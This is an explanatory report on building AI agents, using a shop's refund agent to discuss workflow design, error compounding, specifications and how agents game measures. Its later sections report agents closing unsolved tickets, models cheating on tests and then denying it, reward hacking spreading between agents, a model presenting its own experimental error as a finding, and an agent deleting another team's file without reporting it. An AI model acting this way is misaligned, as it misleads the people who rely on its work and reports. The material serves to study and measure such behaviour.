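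The results depended heavily on the task. A coordinated team did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of the problem at the same time. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a task. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for current ones.

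The results also depended on how the agents dealt with one another. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. A coordinator can catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer, much as the shop's check of the payment reference can catch a false report of completion.

Both studies tested teams that one developer had built and could redesign, and neither tested binding commitments or agents from separate companies. Their results suggest that the shop shouldn't add agents for its internal work without a good reason. Looking up the order, choosing the remedy and ordering the payment depend on one another, like the steps of the Minecraft task, so one agent may well do better than three. This reasoning doesn't extend to the payment company, whose agent the shop can't merge with its own.

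## Whether agents that choose their own steps are reliable enough

A model that chooses its own steps can handle a message nobody foresaw, but it can make a mistake at each one. This worries developers because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps, so it matters less for a refund than for a task with hundreds of steps.

### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. For 99% of 20-step runs to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

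The model-directed agent made four model calls to handle the refund for the cracked lamp, so if each call is correct 99% of the time, it would succeed 96% of the time. The state machine made two calls and would succeed 98% of the time. Errors compound in both designs, and a workflow with 20 model calls is no more reliable than an agent with 20. A fixed order of steps helps mainly by letting code make some of the decisions.

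Checks can help a great deal too. Suppose the harness checks every step and repeats it once if the check finds an error. If the check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step, a step still ends up wrong with probability

0.01 · (1 − c) + 0.01 · c · 0.01

The first term covers errors the check misses, and the second covers errors it catches but the retry makes again.

| Errors the check catches | Steps that end up wrong | Runs of 20 steps that succeed |
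|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% |
| Half | 0.505% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.109% | 98% |
| All | 0.01% | 99.8% |

These figures are right only if the second try is independent of the first. As with the state machine's retries, an unclear message will probably cause the same mistake twice, so the actual gain is smaller.

A model-directed agent can also recover from errors that no developer wrote a check for. If the model mistypes an order number and the lookup returns nothing, it can read the empty result and ask the customer. A workflow can recover only from errors that its developers wrote code to handle. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show which design is more reliable.

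### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent handles a certain complaint correctly with probability p, and it gets k independent tries. Researchers use two measures:

- pass@k, the chance of at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time: pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, the first is 99.99% and the second is 66%, although both describe the same agent.

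The first measure is useful when there is a way to identify a successful attempt. A programmer with thorough tests can run a coding agent four times and keep a version that passes, provided the agent hasn't found a way to pass the tests without doing the work. The shop needs the second measure because it can't issue a refund several times and choose the best attempt. If four customers report the same cracked lamp, all four should get the right answer.

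*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when they needed only one correct answer in several tries. But they answered all the variants in a group correctly on every try for an average of only 85.8% of groups, so they made at least one mistake in about one group in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

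The questions are harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models got wrong. They also tested the models without tools or harnesses, so the scores don't show how often a whole agent run fails. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A shop that asks customers for a photo of the damage should be more careful with the model's reading of the photo than its reading of the message.

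### What teams had deployed by late 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest study of agents in use, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilots serving real users. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about deployed systems.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, a system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent works out how to complete each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

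In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five, based on 60 responses to that question. A system with short runs can still choose its own steps. The model-directed refund agent needed only four model calls for the lamp, which could count as a short run, but no developer wrote the sequence.

Reliability was the main difficulty, and teams dealt with it largely by restricting the agent. For example, an agent that investigates faults in a live system could write reports for engineers but not change anything. In the survey, 74% of respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check the agent's output. Even so, among respondents who had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent.

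The sample limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The researchers distributed the survey through events, an online course and social media, which probably also favoured people close to their network. The main analysis covers only systems that had reached users. Without a comparable group of abandoned projects, it can't show that fixed workflows made these systems succeed.

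The data also end in November 2025. Teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have appeared since. A team that stopped its agent after five steps because of o3's mistakes might choose a different limit today.

### The same tasks with fixed and model-directed steps

In 2024, a system that followed fixed steps could beat agents even at programming. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that finds the relevant code, writes a repair and checks it, without letting the model decide what to do next. It fixed 96 of the 300 software problems in a test called SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at a cost of $0.70 each. No open-source agent had done better at the time. The argument for this design rested partly on the limited abilities of models in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's coding agents.

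A more recent comparison comes from Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. Over about six weeks, they built fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks. They then gave the same tools to a model-directed loop and ran both with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each cell below shows the share of correct results and the cost of 100 cases:

| Task | Fixed order | Model-directed |
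|---|---|---|
| Calculations from financial reports | 75%, $0.12 | 32%, $0.95 |
| Applying tax rules | 50%, $1.01 | 15%, $3.49 |
| Working out a date from a description | 84%, $0.28 | 93%, $0.99 |
| Customer service for an online shop | 52%, $4.75 | 56%, $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64%, $0.70 | 56%, $1.66 |

The fixed order of steps did better on 12 tasks, and the loop in which the model chose the steps did better on seven. The loop's tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly or misused the tool.

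The online shop, from a benchmark called τ-bench, is the closest to the refund agent. The model-directed loop did four points better there, but with only a hundred cases that gap could easily be chance. It also cost more per success, about 12.6 cents against 9.1. The fixed design had some flexibility too, since it used a model call to choose between several workflows. Both versions failed on more than two-fifths of the cases, so on this evidence neither should handle refunds unsupervised with that model.

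The comparison somewhat favours the fixed order, because people had spent weeks refining the workflows while the loop got a standard prompt. The results therefore reflect both the engineers' knowledge and the effect of keeping control in code. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also well behind the current best models, which probably make fewer faulty tool calls.

Dividing a task into steps can make the answers less accurate. On questions about a small table of penguins, a single model call with no tools got 93% right, compared with 63% for the workflow and 72% for the loop.

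Kumar and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write and revise workflows around the engineers' tools. On eight tasks, these workflows averaged 69%, against 55% for the hand-written ones, and cost less to run. The 69% somewhat overstates their performance because it comes from the best of several rounds. For some tasks, the model wrote ordinary programs that solved the puzzles without any model calls, which is possible only when the inputs follow a regular pattern. Still, a company could get the benefits of a fixed order of steps without its engineers writing every step.

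Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. In a healthcare task in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an autonomous agent took 207 seconds per patient and cost 18.7 cents per report, while scripted automation took 16 seconds and cost 3 cents. The experiment did not fully test what happens when the screens change, which is where an agent should have an advantage. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), agents that reviewed their own work while collecting dataset names from research papers recorded 165 to 168 datasets, compared with 158 for a fixed workflow. There was no complete list of right answers, so nobody can tell how many of the extra ones were correct.

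Agents had a clearer advantage in repairing social scientists' code so that others could reproduce the results. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder succeeded notably more often as an agent than in a prompt-based workflow. In Lwin and Kumar's translations from COBOL, runs more often produced a program that passed every test when the model chose its own steps.

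Feedback may explain part of this pattern. Broken code usually produces an error message that an agent can act on, while a wrong tax calculation looks much like a right one. Feedback doesn't explain all the results, since the model-directed loop also did better at working out dates, where it got no such signal.

### Work that builds on earlier work

The formula 0.99ⁿ counts a run as failed after its first error. But on a long project, the work continues after an error, and later steps build on the mistake. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with the benchmark Cao cites under its earlier name, EvoClaw. The benchmark contains 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. A typical goal involves changes to about 27 files.

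Deng and colleagues ran the goals in two ways. In the isolated version, the agent began each goal with a correct copy of the code. In the continuous version, it began with whatever it had produced so far. Each goal's score combines two fractions. Recall is the share of the required tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that passed before:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

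The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). An agent that makes all 17 required tests pass but breaks 17 others has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.51, so it scores 0.68.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best continuous score, at 38%. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the goals. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the isolated version and 21.1% in the continuous one. The goals were the same in both, so most of the difference came from the state of the code the agent had to build on.

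Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision stopped improving. They introduced faults faster than they repaired them, and those faults spread to later goals. Exploring the code first and running tests regularly helped, but allowing more attempts did not reliably help. GPT 5.3-Codex worked for 18.75 hours per project in a harness that allowed up to 3,000 attempts per goal. It scored slightly higher in OpenAI's own harness, where it worked for 8.23 hours.

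All these agents chose their own steps, so the results don't show whether a fixed order would have done better. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and new models were improving quickly. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.85% and its successor scored 36.29%.

Refunds mostly avoid this problem because the agent starts over with each order. The exception is an agent that keeps notes on past customers. If it wrongly records that a customer has already had a refund, it may reject that customer's next valid claim and record that refusal too.

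### What the newest models can finish

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and had written a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Arguments based on what agents could not do in 2025 therefore need newer evidence, although a company's list of successes doesn't show how often its model fails.

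Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could take over its own work, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every requirement, because otherwise someone has to find and fix the errors. Hong repeated the test with newer models in November, and again none met every requirement (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

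One of the October failures shows how an early mistake can go uncorrected through the end of a task. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A rule that stopped the experiment when many runs returned no answer would have caught this, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem.

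Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Succeeding most of the time can be good enough for charts, which a colleague can check before publication, but it would be a poor standard for payments that nobody reviews.

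### Which tasks favour which design

A fixed order of steps makes most sense when developers know the steps, the same kind of case comes up often, and a wrong result is hard to spot or reverse. Most refunds meet these conditions. Letting the model choose makes more sense when the next step depends on what the last one found, and when someone can test the result and discard a bad attempt. This is usually true of repairing a program and of searching old orders to find out what a customer means by "the same thing happened as last time".

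The price of the model calls should hardly affect the shop's choice. At the τ-bench costs, letting the model choose the steps adds about 2.3 cents per case. If an employee earning $24 an hour spends five minutes on each case the workflow can't handle, that case costs $2, so the agent would pay for itself by settling one extra case in about 88. However, one wrongful $120 refund would cancel the savings from 60 such cases. The shop can therefore let the model investigate freely, but should be much stricter about what triggers a payment.

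For long projects, the drop from over 80% to 38% is a reason to check the work between tasks, regardless of who chooses the steps. If a person or a test suite finds the errors and they are fixed before the next task begins, the agent works under conditions closer to those in the isolated version. This takes time and depends on tests that detect what the agent broke.

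## How much of the intended behaviour can be written down

Checking an agent's work requires some statement of what it should have done. Developers who let a model choose the steps no longer write every branch, but they still have to state what the agent is for, what it may do and when it should give up.

### What the shop still has to state

The specification for the refund agent might contain these items:

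| Item | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Settle complaints about damaged goods: send a replacement if it can arrive in time, otherwise refund the price |
| Acceptance test | The remedy covers exactly the damaged items, the payment record matches, and the customer has a message explaining the outcome |
| Information sources | Prices from the order, delivery times from the stock system, approvals only from the supervisor's record |
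| Authority | Up to $200 per order without approval |
| Prohibited actions | Paying a card that didn't pay for the order; promising a delivery date that the stock system doesn't show |
| Limits | Ten tool calls, five minutes and 20 cents of model use per case |
| Stopping or asking | Ask the customer if it is unclear which item broke; hand over to an employee if anyone was hurt or a limit runs out |
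| Records | The trace, the version of the policy in force, and the reason for the chosen remedy |

Small differences in wording matter. If the $200 limit applied to each payment instead of each order, the agent could refund two cracked lamps at $120 each, a total of $240, without approval. Making a separate payment for each lamp would be natural, and a gateway that compares each requested payment with $200 would let both through.

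A goal can also be too vague to test. Ge and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises code. A request for a concise summary doesn't specify whether the reader wants to know how the code works inside, what other programs can rely on it to do or how to maintain it. The developers have to find out who the readers are before judging a summary.

*Contractual Skills* (2026), a design proposal for company agents, recommends setting boundaries for customer commitments, private data, evidence, tools and the division of work between roles. For evidence, this means the refund agent's records should distinguish damage visible in a photo from damage the customer only described, because an employee who reviews the case later may treat the two differently.

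### Why the list stays incomplete

Contracts between people have gaps too. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) consider an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas, even though it looks complete.

Economists have several explanations for such gaps, and most of them apply to the refund agent. Perhaps nobody at the shop imagined that a customer would want the replacement sent to a sister. Writing a rule for a rare case can take longer than handling the case when it comes up. Some conditions are impossible to check. The shop may want to pay only for damage in transit, but it can't see who dropped the lamp. Leaving a gap on purpose can also make sense, because the shop will know better which rules it needs after a month of complaints about a new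 product.

When people make contracts with each other, courts and shared norms fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. The contract has an implied term against breaking things, and a person who ignores it may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for the damage.

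Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need norms from outside the objective that their designers write. They don't think building one community's norms into the system would solve the problem, because norms depend so much on the setting. The vase may not matter if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but it may if the patients consider it sacred.

Economists who study incomplete contracts ask who should have authority over whatever the contract leaves open. The shop could give that authority to its duty manager, with a line that sends them every case outside the policy. The agent would still have to recognise such cases.

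### Defaults that nobody wrote

The robot in the example learned only from its reward. A language model has also learned from text in which people take care of other people's belongings, so developers rarely need to tell it to be careful with vases. The refund agent will probably apologise for the cracked lamp and reply in the customer's language without being told to. A specification can be much shorter than the incompleteness argument suggests, because the model meets many ordinary expectations by default.

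Defaults cause trouble when the shop's practice differs from the usual one. Many shops want damaged goods back before they pay. If this shop doesn't, the agent might still ask the family to return the lamp, which they have no time to do before Friday.

Gaps in the specification also cause trouble where reasonable people disagree. One manager would pay a loyal customer without asking for a photo, and another would consider that unfair to everyone else. If the specification doesn't cover the point, the model will do one or the other, and the shop may not notice that there was a choice.

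Unlike the agent, the person carrying boxes also has a job and a reputation to lose. A model can describe a norm correctly and still not act on it, and the shop can't charge it for the vase.

The shop can find some defaults before release by running the agent on invented complaints and having employees mark the ones they would have handled differently. Each disagreement shows where the specification may need another line.

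### What developers write

Most evidence about written instructions comes from coding agents, because developers often publish the instructions with the code. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched 32,564 established open-source projects in February 2026. They found configuration for coding agents in 2,926 and kept 2,853 after removing empty files and other false matches.

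Of these projects, 90.6% had a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md that the harness gives the model at the start of each session. Only 158 projects had skills, which are folders of instructions that the model loads when a task seems to need them. About 86% of the 601 skills contained no scripts or other supporting material. For each of the four main tools, fewer than a fifth of the projects had hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points and that can enforce a rule in code. Most of these developers were therefore relying on the model to follow written text. The study covers only public projects, and a file's presence doesn't prove that anyone still uses it.

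*GitSkills* (2026) counted about 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, and roughly half of the files were copies of others. The model decides whether to load a skill by comparing its description with the task, and no compiler checks that decision. If the model doesn't load a skill during a session, the rules in that skill have no effect.

The files contain much more about how to do the work than about limits on the agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,300 context files by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. About 70% covered implementation details and 62% covered commands for building and running the program, but only 14.5% mentioned security. For the refund agent, the equivalent would often be a file that describes its tools but not the actions it is prohibited from taking.

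Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, examined 878 skills for cybersecurity work, looking for four things a reader needs in order to know what to expect:

| What the skill states | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Inputs, tools or prerequisites | 92.1% |
| The form of the output | 63.0% |
| Limits on what it covers | 51.4% |
| An example task or result | 19.0% |
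| All four | 2.3% |

These figures are approximate because a program counted headings and phrases such as "out of scope", and nobody checked its results by hand. Wen also looked closely at six skills for detecting suspicious network traffic, only one of which showed a sample result. For the other five, a reader had to study the accompanying code for details such as which command to run or which fields the output would contain.

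Published advice has had little visible effect. Hong and Imani (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected recommended practices from 29 sources and found that over 99% of skill files broke at least one. A single breach may be harmless when there are so many recommendations, but the breaches rarely disappeared as the files changed.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, according to a summary by Ge and colleagues. The developers maintained instruction files and adjusted lists of prohibited actions as they went. They found it hard to decide how explicitly to state their goals and constraints. Twelve of the 17 worked for one organisation, so their habits may not be typical.

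### What the instructions achieve

Written instructions can change how an agent works. In another study that Ge and colleagues describe, Hagar and Diakopoulos gave an agent the same investigative journalism task under three configurations. The first added no instructions. The second emphasised defensibility and required the agent to document how it transformed the data and get approval for ambiguous decisions. The third emphasised efficiency and let the agent continue in more cases without asking. The runs differed in how well a reader could trace the results to their sources, how easy the work was to review and when the agent consulted a person. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the study compared three runs of one task.

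Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether context files help agents finish programming tasks. They tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from well-known projects. They also used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. The agents worked without a file, with a file that a model had generated, or, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own file:

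| Context file | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The agents responded to the instructions. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Descriptions of how the project was organised did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

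One possible explanation is that the models already knew much of what the files contained. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python projects, and they note that models may already know Python's tools and conventions because the language is so common in training data. They recommend writing down only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project. OpenAI's team also moved to a short instruction file, although the length of the file made no significant difference in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment.

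The experiment counted an agent as successful if its code passed the tests, but many instructions concern things that tests don't measure, such as whether the code follows the team's conventions. Similarly, an agent could refund the right amount for the lamp without consulting the shop's refund policy, but the shop would still want the policy for cases where the usual answer is wrong. The effect of context files on cost is also unsettled, because an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Voria and colleagues cite, associated the files with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens.

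Voria and colleagues instead checked individual instructions against 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects. They extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and used a model to sort them. At most 44% were explicit, described a concrete action and left evidence in the files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. Similarly, if the refund agent is told to "look up the order before replying", the shop needs the trace to check that it did, because the reply alone doesn't show this.

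Voria and colleagues then had a model write small programs to test for compliance, and could apply them to 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some. Average compliance was 49% for instructions about testing and 64% for instructions about how to write the code.

The measurements are rough. Half the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so the result could only be all or nothing. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. A manual check found that about three in ten of the compliance programs were wrong. Some were too strict, for example because they treated an illustrative file name as a requirement, and others passed changes they should have ignored.

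These results seem to conflict with the finding that agents follow context files well. Gloaguen and colleagues mostly measured whether agents used the tools a file named, and instructions to use a tool are among the easiest to follow. Voria and colleagues covered a much wider range of instructions, in projects where the agent had other work to do.

If agents tend to follow an instruction either always or never, the shop can find most of the instructions that don't work by trying each one a few times. A few trials can still miss rare failures, so the $200 limit should stay in code. Agents can also follow instructions too strictly, as when GPT-4o, given a policy, kept asking for confirmation it already had.

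### When the specification is the main product

In spec-driven development, developers mainly write and maintain a specification, and agents derive the code, tests and documentation from it. To change the program, a developer edits the specification and has an agent update the rest. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a developer chats with an assistant and accepts whatever seems right. The reasons for the code then remain in a conversation that people rarely keep, and the same request may produce different code next time.

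A specification gives reviewers something to compare the code with, which matters more as agents produce more code. Díaz and colleagues cite an industry report on over 10,000 developers in which AI adoption was correlated with 98% more merged changes and a 91% increase in review time. These figures don't show that specifications would shorten the reviews.

Díaz and colleagues also argue that accountability becomes "relative to the specification". Suppose the refund program pays $240 for two lamps in two instalments without approval. If the specification sets the limit at $200 per order, the code violates it, and the shop should look for the fault in how the agent wrote the code or how someone reviewed it. If the specification only requires approval for "refunds above $200", the code follows a fair reading of it, and the people listed in the version history as approving that sentence need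 to reconsider it.

This method can't assign responsibility for a default, because there is no written sentence to compare the behaviour with. Díaz and colleagues present their account as a first step. They rely mostly on practitioners' reports and talks, and have not tested whether teams trace faults more easily with this method.

A common-sense objection is that a specification detailed enough to settle every case is already a program. The shop's rule for choosing a remedy is a good test. In English it might read: "Send a replacement if the customer accepts one and it will arrive by the date they need it. Otherwise refund the price of the damaged items." In code it is about as long:

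```
if accepts_replacement and (needed_by is None or arrival <= needed_by):
    send_replacement()
else:
    refund(sum(price[i] for i in damaged_items))
```

The code also covers the case where a customer gives no date, which the English leaves to the reader's common sense. Adding that case and every similar one to the English would make it longer than the code, and still less exact. *Skillware* (2026) observes that natural-language instructions can guide execution but lack the grammar and determinism of a programming language.

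The objection is much weaker when the program needs a lot of code whose details don matter to its users. OpenAI's engineers could write in one line that the program must start in under 800 milliseconds, but meeting that requirement might take changes throughout the code. The more choices about the code a specification leaves open, the more work it saves. The refund rule leaves almost nothing open, so the shop gains little by writing it in English and having an agent translate it into code. The shop would gain more by specifying the screen where the supervisor approves refunds, because it cares what the screen shows but hardly cares how the code draws it.

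Developers can also combine the two. *Skillware* describes instructions in which language determines when an exact calculation is needed and a script performs it. The state machine divides the refund task in the same way.

### Agreeing on what to write

All of this assumes that the shop knows what it wants. Working that out is the job of requirements engineering. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers and found that only 26 covered requirements engineering, compared with 215 on testing and 127 on design, though a paper could count towards several stages. This ranking is less certain than it appears, because they calculate that reclassifying the doubtful papers in a separate sample of 150 could reverse it.

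Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees about a planned chatbot for personnel questions. The employees worried about unreliable answers, so the developers required the chatbot to cite sources that people can check, and to decline to answer when it has none. In a tool called Yuma, an agent asks the user about goals and constraints, then writes a specification. The tool then proposes a design, which the user reviews before anything is built. Yuma's developers have not yet tested it with users. None of the work on requirements in the main survey had evidence from production use, long-term observation or independent replication.

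Both projects focus on finding out what people want, which is easier when those people agree. A shop's support staff may want the agent to pay loyal customers at once, while the shop's accountant wants a photo first. Ge and colleagues identify open questions about how to rank conflicting requests, how the people affected can agree on a revision, and how to check that the new version preserves behaviour they had already accepted.

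## When an agent meets the stated goal and misses its purpose

Even when a shop's staff agree on what they want an agent to achieve, they need a way to measure whether it does. Checking whether a customer's problem is solved takes time, so the shop may count something easier, such as closed tickets. The count works as long as the agent closes tickets only by solving the customer's problem.

### A hundred refund tickets

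Suppose the shop tries two agents on the same 100 complaints. Agent A solves 70, closes those and hands the other 30 to an employee. Agent B closes all 100 but solves only 40, and the other 60 customers get a polite message and no remedy. Which agent wins depends on the score:

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One point per closed ticket | 70 | 100 |
| One point per solved ticket | 70 | 40 |
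| Closed tickets, minus 1 for each customer who complains again | 70 | 80 |
| Closed tickets, minus 2 for each customer who complains again | 70 | 60 |
| Share of closed tickets that are solved | 100% | 40% |

The rows with a penalty assume that a third of B's 60 neglected customers write back and that none of A's do. If a share q of the 60 write back and B loses λ points for each, B scores 100 − 60qλ, so A scores higher only if qλ is above 0.5. If fewer customers write back, the penalty has to be larger for A to come out ahead. The score in the last row has a different weakness, because an agent that closed one easy ticket and handed over the other 99 would also get 100%.

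The shop could instead keep the original score and add a constraint. If the ticket tool can't close a ticket until the shop's records show a payment or a delivered replacement, B can close only 40, and A scores higher. But an agent could still close all 100 tickets by paying everyone who writes, even customers the shop doesn't owe, so the shop would also have to check the claims.

An employee could also check five closed tickets at random. With agent B, the chance of finding at least one unsolved ticket is over 99%. If an agent closed 100 tickets and only three were unsolved, the same check would miss all three about 86% of the time.

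The refund agent's model never trained on the shop's ticket count, but the count can still affect how the agent behaves. The instructions may mention a target, or the shop may compare two versions of the agent by ticket count and pick B. A measure used as the reward during training has a more direct effect, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

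*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to land an aircraft in a simulator. It found a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score. The algorithm kept whatever scored best and had no concept of cheating. Andre and Russell's mail robot learned to loiter in much the same way.

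### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Agent B's 60 unsolved tickets could have several explanations:

| Cause | What happened at the shop | Evidence in the trace | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete goal | The instructions say "close every ticket today" and don't mention tickets the agent can't solve | The agent closes them openly and breaks no stated rule | Rewrite the goal |
| Faulty test | The instructions require a remedy, but the check only looks for the word "refund" in the last message | The message passes the check, but no payment followed | Fix the check |
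| Habit acquired in training | The instructions forbid closing unsolved tickets, but the agent records remedies that it never provided | The agent restates the rule and then works around it, and does the same on unrelated tasks | Restrict its tools, and retrain or replace the model |
| Ordinary error | The agent confuses two order numbers | The mistakes vary between runs and lower the score as often as they raise it | Clearer tool results, checks and retries |

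Stated goals can be incomplete, as contracts between people can, and better wording may fill the gap. Better wording does little to stop an agent from confusing order numbers. If an agent uses a shortcut to get past a check, fixing the check stops that shortcut, but an agent that habitually looks for shortcuts may find another.

A single trace may have more than one possible cause, so the shop should run the same tickets again with one thing changed. If the agent stops closing unsolved tickets once the goal covers them, the goal was probably the cause. If it still closes them, the shop can repair the check, and then try another model with the same instructions. Several runs with nothing changed will show whether the mistakes vary from run to run.

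The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The reasoning a model writes down as it works may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The shop should therefore rely mainly on what the agent did, and compare the trace with its payment records.

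An agent can also pick up a shortcut from other agents, and the resulting behavior may look like a habit from training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

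If the shop's refund agents read one another's old cases, the shop should remove a bad example from the shared notes instead of marking it as wrong. Removing it may not be enough for agents that still have it in their context. When Vaid gave such agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

### How often agents cheat

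The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

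Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model's maker alone is a poor predictor of how often it cheats, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon did so in only 8.0% of runs.

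"Cheating" here covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A shop would need the results for the scenarios most like its own work.

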